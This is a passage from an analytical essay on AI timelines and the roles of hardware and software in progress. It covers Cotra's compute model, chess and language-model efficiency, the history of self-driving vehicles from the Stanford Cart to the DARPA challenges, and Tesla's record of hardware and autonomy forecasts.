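Crox also got 2030 when he put the measurements into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development. Correcting only the rate for methods in the run-through gives about 2032. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, had already moved his median for human-level AI to 2030 or earlier. He criticised Cotra for entering the rates for prices and methods as fixed numbers. If she had given each a range, the model would have put more probability on early dates.

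The new date is also open to doubt, because it assumes that companies can keep multiplying their training compute by 3.6 every year and that brain-sized networks with a medium horizon are the right comparison. If training compute has kept growing at that rate since Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. After six years of better methods, matching those runs with 2020 methods would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. That is 300 times the median estimate for a human lifetime and about a third of the median for the short horizon.

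Besides proving theorems, models at this level often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they haven't pushed world economic growth anywhere near 30%. Cotra's forecast was about that change in the economy, so her median of 2050 looks late but can't yet be shown to be wrong.

Alexander thinks current abilities rule out the short horizon, since models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and this has not been enough. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of the task the trained model can perform. Companies still do much of their training by having models predict the next word, and the resulting models can work for hours. This suggests that models learn more about long tasks from short examples than she feared, which favours her lower estimates.

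### How much of the progress came from hardware?

Even an accurate forecast of effective compute would not establish how much the hardware contributes. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made the best-known case for hardware in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought search and learning were the general methods that could keep using more computation.

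Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that the networks that had transformed computer vision relied on human knowledge. Their designers had built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture, so the network didn't have to learn to recognize it separately in every position. People had also designed each network's structure and collected and labelled its data. Brooks thought a fair comparison should count this human work as well as the cost of the computing. He also doubted that Moore's law would keep making up for inefficient methods.

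Sutton and Brooks disagree less about the history than the titles of their essays suggest. The methods Sutton describes as winning were human inventions, and most of Brooks's examples of ingenuity were ways of making a network learn well from large amounts of data. They don't settle how much of the progress came from human ingenuity and how much from computing power and data.

Chess allows a direct test of how much hardware and software each contributed, because people can run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Alexander's 2022 essay reports a comparison that the AI researcher Paul Christiano commissioned. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the winner's computing far more than 1,000 times cheaper. By this measure hardware contributed more, but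 the answer depends on which year's performance one tries to match. Software looks far more important for matching the programs of 2015, because the 1995 program could not play that well with any practical amount of computing.

Language models show a similar pattern. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, but they still attributed most of the overall improvement to increased compute. Earlier estimates implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, and in 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find its sources. They removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

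Most of the missing gain appeared only at large scale. Researchers had replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with one another. The transformer saves little compute in small models, but its error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. After accounting for this effect of scale, Gundlach's team could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

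Suppose, for example, that two methods start with the same error, which falls as C^−0.10 with the old method and as C^−0.12 with the new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2, so the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.2. That factor is 10 at 10^5 units of compute, 100 at 10^10 and 1,000 at 10^15, even though nobody has improved the new method. A researcher who measured the saving each year as companies bought more computers would record rapid algorithmic progress, which would stop if the companies stopped buying more.

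This makes it risky to treat methods and hardware as separate trends, as Cotra's model does. Some of the threefold yearly gain in efficiency may depend on the growth in compute. If that growth slowed, efficiency gains might slow too, and both slowdowns would push back the 2030 date. A laboratory limited to small models should also expect new methods to yield much less than a threefold gain each year.

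It also limits what anyone can learn from the past. Suppose a test score rises by ten points a year while computing power and the efficiency of methods both double every year. The record would look the same whether computing power was responsible for all ten points, five or none. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whom Alexander quotes, made this point about computing power and researchers' labour. He suggested separating the two by looking at experiments such as the chess comparison, or at periods when one input changed suddenly. He thought this evidence favoured hardware, partly because, as Moravec argued, researchers find new methods once they have the computing power to try them.

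Progress in AI also leads companies to use more computing power. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew about 10 billion-fold between 2010 and 2022. Moore's law alone would have produced a 64-fold increase over those twelve years. Better chip designs added to that, but much of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer because neural networks had begun to work. A graph of AI's abilities against computing power over those years therefore partly reflects investors' confidence in the methods. The trend may continue for as long as the money and the new ideas do, but forecasters can't use it to work out what faster chips would have achieved without them.

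## How much did the first self-driving vehicles owe to faster computers?

Moravec thought self-driving vehicles were good evidence that machines' abilities follow their hardware. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he pointed out that robot vehicles had driven themselves across whole countries in the 1990s, soon after research computers got past 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). He had written in 1998 that a program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow complicated grey patches at 10, as the early self-driving vans did, and follow a road at 100.

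The researchers who built these vehicles recorded how fast and how far each one drove and which computers it used, so we can estimate how much of the improvement came from the computers.

### The Stanford Cart

The Cart was a wheeled platform with a television camera. A mainframe computer in the laboratory controlled the Cart by radio. In 1971 a Stanford student, Rod Schmidt, got it to follow a white line for about 15 metres at a slow walking pace. His program processed only a tenth of each picture.

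By 1979 Moravec's program for steering around obstacles was working, and it moved the Cart in steps of a little under a metre. At each stop the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive points, such as corners, and used how far each one shifted between pictures to calculate its distance. Then it planned a path and moved the Cart forward. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) reports that each metre took 10 to 15 minutes and a 20-metre course took five hours. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the mainframe's speed as about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), while *1960 – Stanford Cart*, a page on the history of the vehicle, gives it as 2.5 MIPS.

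The slow computer caused mistakes as well as delays. Outdoors, the program often used the sharp edges of shadows as landmarks, but the shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops.

But a faster processor would have solved only part of the problem. About a third of the time went on digitising the pictures, because the equipment was so unreliable that the program had to take 30 copies of each picture and average the good ones. Another third went on basic vision, and the rest on mapping and planning. Running only the basic vision 100 times faster would have cut 15 minutes to about 10. Moravec later found that modest changes to the program would have prevented most of the failures.

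The sliding camera had mattered more than any change in the computer. An earlier version of the program compared pictures taken as the Cart rolled forward, and it miscalculated on 10% to 20% of the steps. Even at 10%, it would have completed 20 steps without an error only about one time in eight. The extra views from the sliding camera "broke the back of the problem", Moravec (1980) wrote in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*. He took the idea from lizards he was keeping, which swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly.

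### Following roads in the 1980s

In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called Strategic Computing. One of its projects was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, or ALV, an eight-wheeled vehicle that had to carry all its own computers. In 1985 it drove 1 kilometre at 3 km/h. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) reports that it drove 4.5 kilometres at up to 10 km/h the next year, and later reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch of road.

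The ALV's vision program took just over two seconds to process each picture, and at top speed the vehicle could travel up to 18 metres between pictures. The engineers therefore looked for methods that needed little calculation. Pavement reflects relatively more blue light than the dirt beside it, so they subtracted the blue part of each picture from the red part, which made the road stand out.

They also fitted a laser scanner, an early form of lidar, which measures distance by timing or comparing reflected light. It supplied about 33,000 distances a second, which saved the computer the heavy calculation needed to work them out from pictures. In 1987 a Jet Propulsion Laboratory program that calculated distances from pairs of camera pictures needed two and a half hours for every 6 metres of travel. That same year the ALV began using its scanner to cross open country at up to 5 km/h.

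The ALV had about 100 MIPS by 1989. The National Research Council observed that road-following speeds had risen about 10,000-fold since 1980, and that this correlated with the increase in computing power. By its own figures, though, computing power had risen only about 200-fold, from half a MIPS. The comparison also starts with the Cart avoiding obstacles and ends with a vehicle following a road, which is an easier task. In 1977, a Japanese vehicle with special hardware had already followed white lines at up to 30 km/h, faster than the ALV ever went.

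Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, got much more speed from about the same computing power. In 1987 his van drove more than 20 kilometres along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 km/h, the fastest its engine allowed (Dickmanns 2002, *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade*). By 1989 the van was using 12 computers of 10 MIPS each.

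Dickmanns's program kept a mathematical model of the road's curve and the van's motion. It used the model to predict where the edges of the lane would appear in the next picture, and examined only small patches around those places. A black-and-white camera delivered about 10 million points a second, so a 120-MIPS system could run only 12 instructions on each, and by Moravec's figure a program needs about 100 to detect an edge. If the program instead examined 12 patches of 1,000 points each, 25 times a second, it would process 300,000 points a second and could run 400 instructions on each. In this example, running 400 instructions on every point from the camera would require a computer about 33 times faster.

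The method relied on the autobahn's gentle curves and clear edges. Shadows, puddles and dirt could confuse the van, and it did not look for obstacles.

### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, tried having the computer learn to steer. His neural network, ALVINN, had 1,217 inputs, most of them pixels from a coarse 30-by-32 camera picture. These fed 29 units in a middle layer, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five of the outputs each stood for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right, and the other indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The network had about 37,000 connections in all. Pomerleau showed it 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, and after each one the training program adjusted the connections to bring the output closer to the correct direction. The vehicle steered in the direction with the strongest output.

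Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN* that training his neural network, also called ALVINN, took half an hour, while colleagues had needed many months to tune a conventional program to a similar standard. The network first drove a van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre a second. The conventional program drove the same path twice as fast, but it used a special parallel computer, while ALVINN ran on an ordinary workstation. By 1990 the network could learn from less than five minutes of a person's driving, and it reached 20 miles an hour, according to *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990). In 1991 it passed 80 km/h (about 50 miles an hour).

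ALVINN's weaknesses came from its training examples. Pomerleau warned that a network shown only good driving would not learn to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. One network trained on a road with tall grass on both sides had trouble after the grass had been cut and turned brown.

### The long drives of 1995

By late 1994 Pomerleau thought ALVINN's training speed and performance were holding it back, and he replaced it with a new program, RALPH, which he wrote in about four months. RALPH found the lane from anything that marked its direction, such as painted lines, ruts and oil stains. In July 1995 Pomerleau and a doctoral student, Todd Jochem, took it from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2% (Crowe and Jochem, 2015, *Back to the Future*). The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves (Carnegie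 Mellon University Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*).

The van had one computer, equivalent to a PC with a 486DX2 chip, and the whole system cost less than $20,000. Intel rated the fastest common version of that chip at about 54 MIPS, roughly half the computing power the ALV had carried in 1989.

In November Dickmanns's group drove a Mercedes, VaMP, more than 1,600 kilometres from Munich to Odense in Denmark. This car controlled its speed as well as its steering, and reached 180 km/h. It made more than 400 lane changes, each at the safety driver's command. The longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 kilometres, according to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. At top speed the safety driver had to watch for distant obstacles.

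A year earlier VaMP had used about 60 processors of roughly 10 MIPS each, or some 600 MIPS in total. The group then switched to processors ten times as fast. Dickmanns says they used the gain to process twice as many pictures a second with a fifth as many processors, which accounts for the whole tenfold increase. The car still did not recognise other vehicles in varied light and weather reliably enough for a manufacturer to sell the system.

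| Vehicle | Computing power | Speed | Distance | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cart, 1979 | 1 to 2.5 MIPS, in the laboratory | 3 to 5 metres an hour | 20 metres | sliding camera |
| ALV, 1985–89 | about 100 MIPS by 1989 | 20 km/h | 4.5 km | laser scanner, colour subtraction |
| Dickmanns's van, 1987–89 | about 120 MIPS by 1989 | 96 km/h | over 20 km | predicting where to look |
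| ALVINN, 1989 | one workstation | 1.8 km/h | 400 metres | learning from examples |
| Navlab 5, 1995 | about 50 MIPS | motorway speeds | 4,585 km | steering only |
| VaMP, 1995 | about 1,200 MIPS | 180 km/h | over 1,600 km | predicting where to look |

### Did 100 MIPS make the difference?

Moravec was right that these drives needed faster computers. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second. If its computer took two seconds to process each picture, as the ALV's did, the car would travel 56 metres between pictures. VaMP processed a picture every 40 milliseconds, so at the same speed it would travel about 1 metre between pictures. Nobody drove far or fast by camera with a general-purpose computer of 1 MIPS, but two groups had crossed whole countries within about five years of researchers getting much faster machines.

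But faster computers explain only part of the change. The Cart took at least ten minutes to travel each metre, so its program would have had to run about 17,000 times faster, or 14 doublings, to drive at 100 km/h. Navlab 5's computer was only about 20 to 50 times as fast as the Cart's, which is four to six doublings. VaMP's computers were nine or ten doublings faster than the Cart's. The rest of the speedup came from programs that ignored most of the picture and from an easier task, since staying in a lane takes much less calculation than mapping a cluttered space. VaMP needed more computing power than Navlab 5 partly because it also tracked other cars.

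A computing speed of 100 MIPS was not a threshold for self-driving. The ALV and Dickmanns's van both had about that much in 1989, but the van drove nearly five times as fast. Navlab 5 crossed the United States with less. By 1996 the ALV's successor in the army's research programme had 4,400 MIPS, 44 times as much as the ALV, and its top speed on paved roads was 44 miles an hour, compared with the ALV's 13. It still had trouble detecting ditches, and its engineers had not shown that it could drive in the wet.

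Moravec's other argument, that cheap computing lets researchers try more things, fits the record better. The ALV had carried a shelter full of computers and generators, while Navlab 5's equipment was portable and ran off the cigarette lighter. Jochem, Pomerleau and colleagues (1995) report in *PANS* that Navlab 5 steered itself for over 6,000 miles in six months, and that earlier systems had been too expensive or inconvenient for long tests.

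### The DARPA challenges

In the early 2000s, researchers based forecasts of self-driving cars on hardware, much as Moravec had done for intelligent machines. Dickmanns estimated that handling colour, texture and wider views would take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, which he did not expect before about 2010. *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated that skilled driving would require between 10^11 and 10^14 instructions a second. The top of that range is Moravec's estimate for the whole human brain. The paper suggested that cars might drive intelligently as soon as 2010 with enough money, but that the work would take about two decades at existing levels of funding.

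DARPA then offered a $1 million prize for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody aboard. Fifteen set off in March 2004. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went the farthest, but got stuck after 7.4 miles. In October 2005 DARPA held a second race, over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, and Sandstorm came second.

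The second race came only 19 months after the first, and in that time chips following Moore's law would have become about twice as powerful. All but one of the 23 starters got further than the best vehicle of 2004, although the course was different and parts of it were easier. Teams had used the time to test their vehicles and fix what went wrong. The Stanford team's vehicle, Stanley, carried six computers, of which three ran the driving software and one recorded data. If each of the three executed one or two instructions per clock cycle, Stanley drove on about 5,000 to 10,000 MIPS. The team left the other two computers idle, so it evidently did not think that more computing power was its greatest need.

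False alarms were a bigger problem. Helmlinger explains in *All in the "Secret Sauce"* that any of the sensors could report objects that were not there, and a team had to decide which sensor to rely on. Stanley built its map of the ground from laser readings taken at slightly different moments, so a small error in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. At first the software wrongly marked about 12% of drivable ground as blocked. The team rewrote it to treat every reading as uncertain and report an obstacle only when a height difference was too large to be a likely measurement error. They tuned it on recordings of a person driving, counting whatever the person drove over as safe, and false alarms fell to about one in 50,000.

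Satellite positioning helped too. In 1995 civilians could get only an approximate position, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) explains that Pomerleau and Jochem used their receiver just to measure speed. The US government stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000. In the desert races, DARPA gave each team a list of coordinates two hours before the start, so the vehicles had the route in advance and only had to find safe ground along it.

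The 2007 Urban Challenge added other traffic and junctions on about 60 miles of streets at a disused air base. Six of the 11 finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won with 20 processor cores, and Stanford came second with eight. Five of the six finishers carried a new spinning lidar that measured about a million points a second, 30 times as many as the ALV's scanner. Older computers could not have used this sensor well, because a 100-MIPS machine would have had only 100 instructions for each point. The methods of 2007 therefore needed faster computers, even though the team with the most computing power did not always win.

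Google hired leading members of both the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its self-driving car project in January 2009. Its founders set a goal of driving ten difficult Californian routes, each about 100 miles long, without a person taking over, and the team met it in less than two years. Staff first drove the roads to record detailed maps, so the car could compare its lidar readings with the maps and did not have to work out every lane and kerb afresh. Google published no figure for the cars' computing power, but computers in general had become only a few times more powerful since the Urban Challenge.

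### What 98% left out

After the 1995 drive, Pomerleau and Jochem said fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. In 2015 Pomerleau thought it would probably take another five or ten years before anyone could buy such a car. That year a car from the supplier Delphi, with software from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off, drove itself for 99% of a 3,400-mile trip from San Francisco to New York. Twenty years of Moore's law had made chips about 1,000 times more powerful, and the share of the distance left to people had fallen from 1.8% to about 1%. This comparison greatly understates the progress, because the newer car did far more than steer, but it shows that the percentage is a poor guide to when cars will no longer need a driver.

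The number of corrections a car needs matters most if it has no driver, and the percentage of miles steered by people doesn't show that number. The 52 miles that people steered in 1995 could have been one long unmarked stretch or hundreds of sudden corrections. VaMP's best stretch of 160 kilometres took between one and two hours at its usual speeds, while Mobileye's target for driving without supervision is ten million hours between failures. Navlab 5's whole journey would have taken about 47 hours at 60 miles an hour, so a car that met Mobileye's target would make that journey more than 200,000 times, on average, between failures.

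Moravec had seen the same problem in factory robots. He wrote in his 2000 essay that customers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down some stairs or rolled over an employee's foot, and that they wanted at least six months between mistakes. He did not apply this standard to the long drives he praised in the same essay. Dickmanns's group came closer to applying it after the trip to Denmark. They listed six improvements for their next car, including colour vision and a stronger telephoto lens, but their main conclusion was that the system had to be able to detect its own errors, a job the safety driver did in 1995.

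## What became of the promise that a car's built-in computer would be enough?

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all the cars it was building had the hardware they would need to drive themselves, substantially more safely than a human driver. Buyers could pay in advance for "Full Self-Driving", or FSD, the software that was supposed to do the driving once Tesla had finished it. Moravec had estimated how fast a computer needed to be and waited for the price to fall, whereas Tesla's customers already had the computer and were waiting for the software.

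Tesla has changed the computer twice since then and plans to change it again. Its announcements are in effect a series of predictions about hardware, each with a date.

| Computer | Operations a second | Memory bandwidth per chip | What Tesla or Musk said of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia computer, 2016 | about 12 trillion | – | all the hardware needed for full self-driving | Tesla replaced it for FSD buyers |
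| HW3, 2019 | 144 trillion | 68 GB/s published, about 28 in practice | everything needed except the software | Musk conceded in April 2026 that it cannot drive unsupervised |
| AI4, 2023 | about 500 trillion | 224 GB/s | will become ten times as safe as a human driver | drives some taxis with nobody at the wheel, but private owners must still watch the road |
| AI5, planned | about 2,500 trillion | – | for humanoid robots first, cars later | volume production due in the second quarter of 2027 |

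By these figures, the speed of the cars' computers rose about 40-fold between 2016 and 2023, doubling roughly every 14 months, which is faster than Moore's law. But as with Moravec's later forecasts, the prediction about what the hardware would make possible failed.

### From the Nvidia computer to HW3

The 2016 computer was too slow to process every picture from the car's cameras. Tesla later said that the version in its cars just before HW3 could process 110 pictures a second. A car's eight cameras, each taking 36 pictures a second, produce 288. HW3 could process 2,300, about eight times as many as needed, when running the network Tesla used in the comparison.

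Tesla designed HW3 itself and presented it to investors in April 2019. Musk told them that the cars now had everything necessary and that only the software had to improve. He said he felt "very confident" predicting robotaxis in 2020, and expected more than a million Teslas to be capable of the job. Tesla fitted HW3 free to older cars whose owners had bought FSD, so in 2019 the company could still keep its 2016 promise by replacing the computer.

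At the same event, Musk said that engineers were already designing a successor about three times as good. In January 2023, shortly before the successor reached customers, he suggested for the sake of argument that HW3 might make a car 200% or 300% safer than a human driver, and the new computer 500% or 600%. He assumed that a faster chip would add safety to a program that already drove better than a person, but Tesla had no such program on either computer.

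### A decade of dates

Musk has also predicted many times when the cars would drive themselves. These are some of the clearest forecasts. The one from October 2026 came from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI.

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | complete autonomy in about two years | end of 2017 | missed |
| October 2016 | a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | end of 2017 | missed |
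| April 2019 | more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | missed |
| January 2022 | full self-driving safer than a person | 2022 | missed |
| October 2024 | unsupervised driving for owners in Texas and California | 2025 | missed |
| July 2025 | robotaxis within reach of half the US population | end of 2025 | missed |
| October 2026 | unsupervised driving in customers' cars | about the second quarter of 2027 | open |
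| December 2026 | unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | 2027 | open |

Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters of human-level AI often placed it 15 to 25 years away. Musk has followed the same pattern on a shorter scale, always placing full self-driving between a few months and about two years away. Dow (2026) observed in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the standard answer had been "end of next year" for a decade, and that in October 2026 it became the middle of next year.

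That October answer was fairly cautious. Elluswamy told investors that customers would get the software already running in Tesla's robotaxis as part of FSD version 15, but could at first use it only inside the areas where Tesla runs robotaxis, according to Lambert. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". He said he would be "shocked" if it did not, according to Trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), an Austrian news agency story. In January 2022 he had said he would be shocked if Tesla did not achieve full self-driving safer than a human that year.

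Musk added that regulators would decide when people could use the software. This makes the forecast harder to score, because the software has not been shown to work unsupervised in a country where nobody may use it that way. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, notes that the forecast was Musk's own and not company guidance. Musk told the same meeting that Tesla had to be "careful about the expansion" of its driverless cars.

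Someone who is 99% confident should be wrong about once in a hundred forecasts. All six forecasts in the table whose deadlines have passed were wrong. They are not independent, since they all failed because of the same unsolved problem, and Tesla is much closer to the goal than in 2016. But the record does not support confidence near 99%.

### Why memory bandwidth limits the network

A car's computer cannot make decisions faster than it can read the network's parameters, or weights, from memory. If it reads every weight once for each new picture, the largest network it can run is:

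largest network = memory bandwidth ÷ pictures a second

Tesla's cameras take 36 pictures a second, and a slower system might decide only ten times a second. Dividing the bandwidth of one chip by each rate gives these limits:

| Chip | Bandwidth | Largest network at 36 a second | Largest network at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 as published | 68 GB/s | 1.9 GB | 6.8 GB |
| HW3 in practice | 28 GB/s | 0.8 GB | 2.8 GB |
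| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 6.2 GB | 22.4 GB |

If each weight takes one byte, HW3 could in practice run a network of about 800 million weights on every picture, and AI4 could run one of about 6.2 billion.

The published speed of HW3 doesn't reflect this limit. Each of its two chips can do 72 trillion operations a second, and using a weight once takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At the published bandwidth, 68 billion one-byte weights reach the chip every second, so it has time to use each one about 530 times. At 28 billion weights a second, it has time to use each one nearly 1,300 times. If the network uses each weight only 50 times, the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

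That was a sensible design in 2019. At the time, the networks that found cars and lane lines slid small pattern detectors across the whole picture, using the same few weights in thousands of places. Each HW3 chip also has 64 megabytes of fast memory, so it can hold much of a small network without going back to main memory. Driving systems have since moved to much larger networks, in which the computer uses many of the weights far fewer times for each decision, so bandwidth matters more than speed. By 2019 Tesla had already fixed the ratio between the chip's speed and its bandwidth, but it could not have known exactly which networks it would want to run in 2026.

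Engineers can work around the limit by storing each weight in half a byte, which doubles the size of network the chip can run, by designing a network that uses only some of its weights for each decision, or by training a small network to imitate a large one. Version 15 of FSD has about ten times as many parameters as version 14 and still runs on AI4, according to *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Either version 14 left most of the chip's capacity unused, or version 15 does not read all its weights for every picture.

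### How Tesla gave up on HW3

In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the HW3 computers of customers who had bought FSD. In April 2026 he conceded that HW3 could not drive unsupervised. By July he still had no timetable for replacements and pointed to computers Tesla was still developing, according to *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler. Before the October earnings call, shareholders ranked a question about free upgrades fifth in a vote. Tesla's head of investor relations read out nine questions, including some ranked lower, but skipped that one, Lambert reports.

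Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected, according to 凤凰网. In December, Musk gave a new explanation, saying that HW3's effective memory bandwidth fell far short of the design. He blamed a fault in the chip's network controller, in a part of the design from an outside supplier, and called it something like a hardware defect.

Which of the two explanations is right matters to owners, because courts may treat a defective part differently from a bad estimate. *Tesla* (2026), an article on the German technology site WinFuture, reports that some American buyers paid up to $15,000 for FSD, and that a group organised in the Netherlands has about 9,500 verified members in 42 countries preparing legal action. An estimated 300,000 owners of HW3 cars bought FSD. Tesla now offers to transfer it to a new car with a discount, but has not announced how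 large the discount will be. Musk did not say when the company discovered the fault.

The defect may well be the reason HW3 cars get only a reduced program, "v14 Lite", but a flawless HW3 would probably not have made the 2019 forecast come true. AI4 does not have the defect, and it has over three times HW3's speed and more than three times the bandwidth HW3 was meant to have, yet its owners still have to watch the road. In 2020 no computer of any size was running a program that could drive a Tesla safely without supervision.

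### Ten billion miles

Musk has set a threshold for data as well as hardware. In January 2026 he wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". He meant the very many kinds of event that drivers rarely encounter.

He had used a similar number in Tesla's second "master plan" of July 2016 to estimate how much evidence regulators would want, rather than how much data a network needs to learn from. He expected regulators around the world to ask for about 6 billion miles, or 10 billion kilometres, before they approved self-driving. Tesla was then collecting about 3 million miles a day, so 6 billion would take five and a half years at that rate.

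Tesla's count of miles driven on FSD was about 7 billion at the end of 2025. By December 2026 it was over 18.3 billion miles (29.5 billion kilometres), according to *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), 凤凰网's summary of the shareholder meeting. The fleet therefore passed 10 billion miles in the first half of 2026, but private owners still have to watch the road after nearly twice that distance.

This does not strictly refute Musk, who wrote that the data was needed but didn't claim it would be enough. But he gave no calculation for the figure of ten billion miles, and it is hard to see what one would be based on. That distance is reasonable for measuring safety. At the American rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 110 deaths over ten billion miles, enough to compare with the car's record. But the death rate can't be used to work out how many miles of data a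 network needs to learn from.

The count is also a poor measure of how much Tesla learns. The company says its fleet generates 500 years of driving data each day, or about 4.4 million hours. That is nearly ten times the entire filtered dataset that Baniodeh and colleagues used at Waymo. Tesla has more ordinary driving data than it can use, so the network probably learned very little from the ten-billionth mile unless something unusual happened during it.

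### The case for Tesla

Tesla's cars have improved greatly, and its supporters can fairly say that critics underestimated how well cameras and one large network would work. Around New Year 2026 a customer, David Moss, travelled about 2,700 miles from Los Angeles to South Carolina in a Model 3, watching the whole way but never having to take over from the software, even to park at chargers. The trip was close to the demonstration Musk had promised for 2017, but it came eight years late and used a computer about 40 times as fast. Carnegie Mellon's minivan covered a similar distance in 1995, though its program only steered.

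Musk told shareholders that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, and more than three quarters of people buying new Teslas in North America in the third quarter of 2026 subscribed to it, according to *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), an account of the meeting by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. These figures suggest that customers find FSD useful. Tesla also reports that cars using FSD have major crashes at a ninth of the American average rate, but a person is supposed to be watching while the software drives, so this rate cannot show how often the cars would crash on their own.

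Tesla began releasing version 15 in North America on 21 November 2026, and says it handles critical safety situations 25 times as well as the previous version. Even on a generous reading of Mobileye's estimate, Tesla's cars were a factor of ten thousand short of Mobileye's target in early 2025. If Tesla's claim means that serious failures have become 25 times rarer, which is a generous assumption, that gap would shrink to a factor of 400, and two more improvements of the same size would close it. If Tesla can keep making such improvements on AI4, Musk's optimism about that computer will look reasonable.

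Tesla already uses cars with AI4 to carry passengers without a driver in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida, although the service is much smaller than Waymo's. This is the best evidence that AI4 may be enough. Whatever is keeping the software from private owners elsewhere, the computer is evidently fast enough to drive on some roads without a person at the wheel, but this doesn't show that it can do so on every road at the required level of safety.

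Musk also says that the software running on AI4 has become about ten times as efficient since early 2025. That would be a doubling about every seven months, close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. He credits training compute, saying that the more of it Tesla uses in the data centre, the more efficiently the model runs in the car. If the gain carried over to older cars, their HW3 computers, which have an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, should now be able to do roughly what AI4 did in early 2025. But AI4 needed a driver to supervise it then, so HW3 buyers would still not have what they paid for.

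### Choosing the chip before the program exists

IT之家 reports that Musk told shareholders he had often thought AI4 had reached its limit, but each time the engineers found a way to double its performance. He meant this as praise for his staff, but it also means that the person who announces which computer is sufficient has repeatedly underestimated AI4, after overestimating HW3 and the computer of 2016. He is now "very confident" that AI4 can reach ten times human safety, and hopes for a hundred times.

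Tesla could not have known in 2016 or 2019 how powerful a computer the car would need, because that depends on the driving program, which nobody had written. McCarthy's 1976 challenge to Moravec also applies to Tesla. If the car had lacked only a fast enough computer, Tesla could have run the finished program slowly in a data centre, on recorded or simulated traffic, and shown that it drove safely. Engineers could then have measured how much speed and memory the program used, worked out how far they could shrink it, and chosen a suitable chip.

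A carmaker must choose a chip years before the car goes on sale, and it can't collect recordings from cameras it hasn't installed. Fitting a powerful computer early and hoping to use it later was therefore defensible. Tesla went further and sold cars on the promise that their built-in computers would be enough for self-driving. When the software came to need more computing power than those computers had, customers were left with inadequate hardware.

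In 2024 Musk expected AI5, the next chip in the series, to arrive in the second half of 2025, but Tesla now plans volume production for the second quarter of 2027. AI5 should have five times the computing power of the two AI4 chips in today's cars, but it will go first to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. According to WinFuture, AI5 and its successor AI6 reportedly use so much electricity that they could shorten a car's range, so Tesla is looking at versions that use less power. Tesla has also reportedly cancelled AI4.5, an intermediate chip that might have replaced HW3, because of memory bandwidth problems.

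## How much does driving improve when compute and data are scaled up?

Tesla changed its cars' computers, neural networks and training data over the same years, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Researchers at Waymo, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto have run better-controlled studies. They trained the same kind of model many times, changing only its size or how much driving it learned from.

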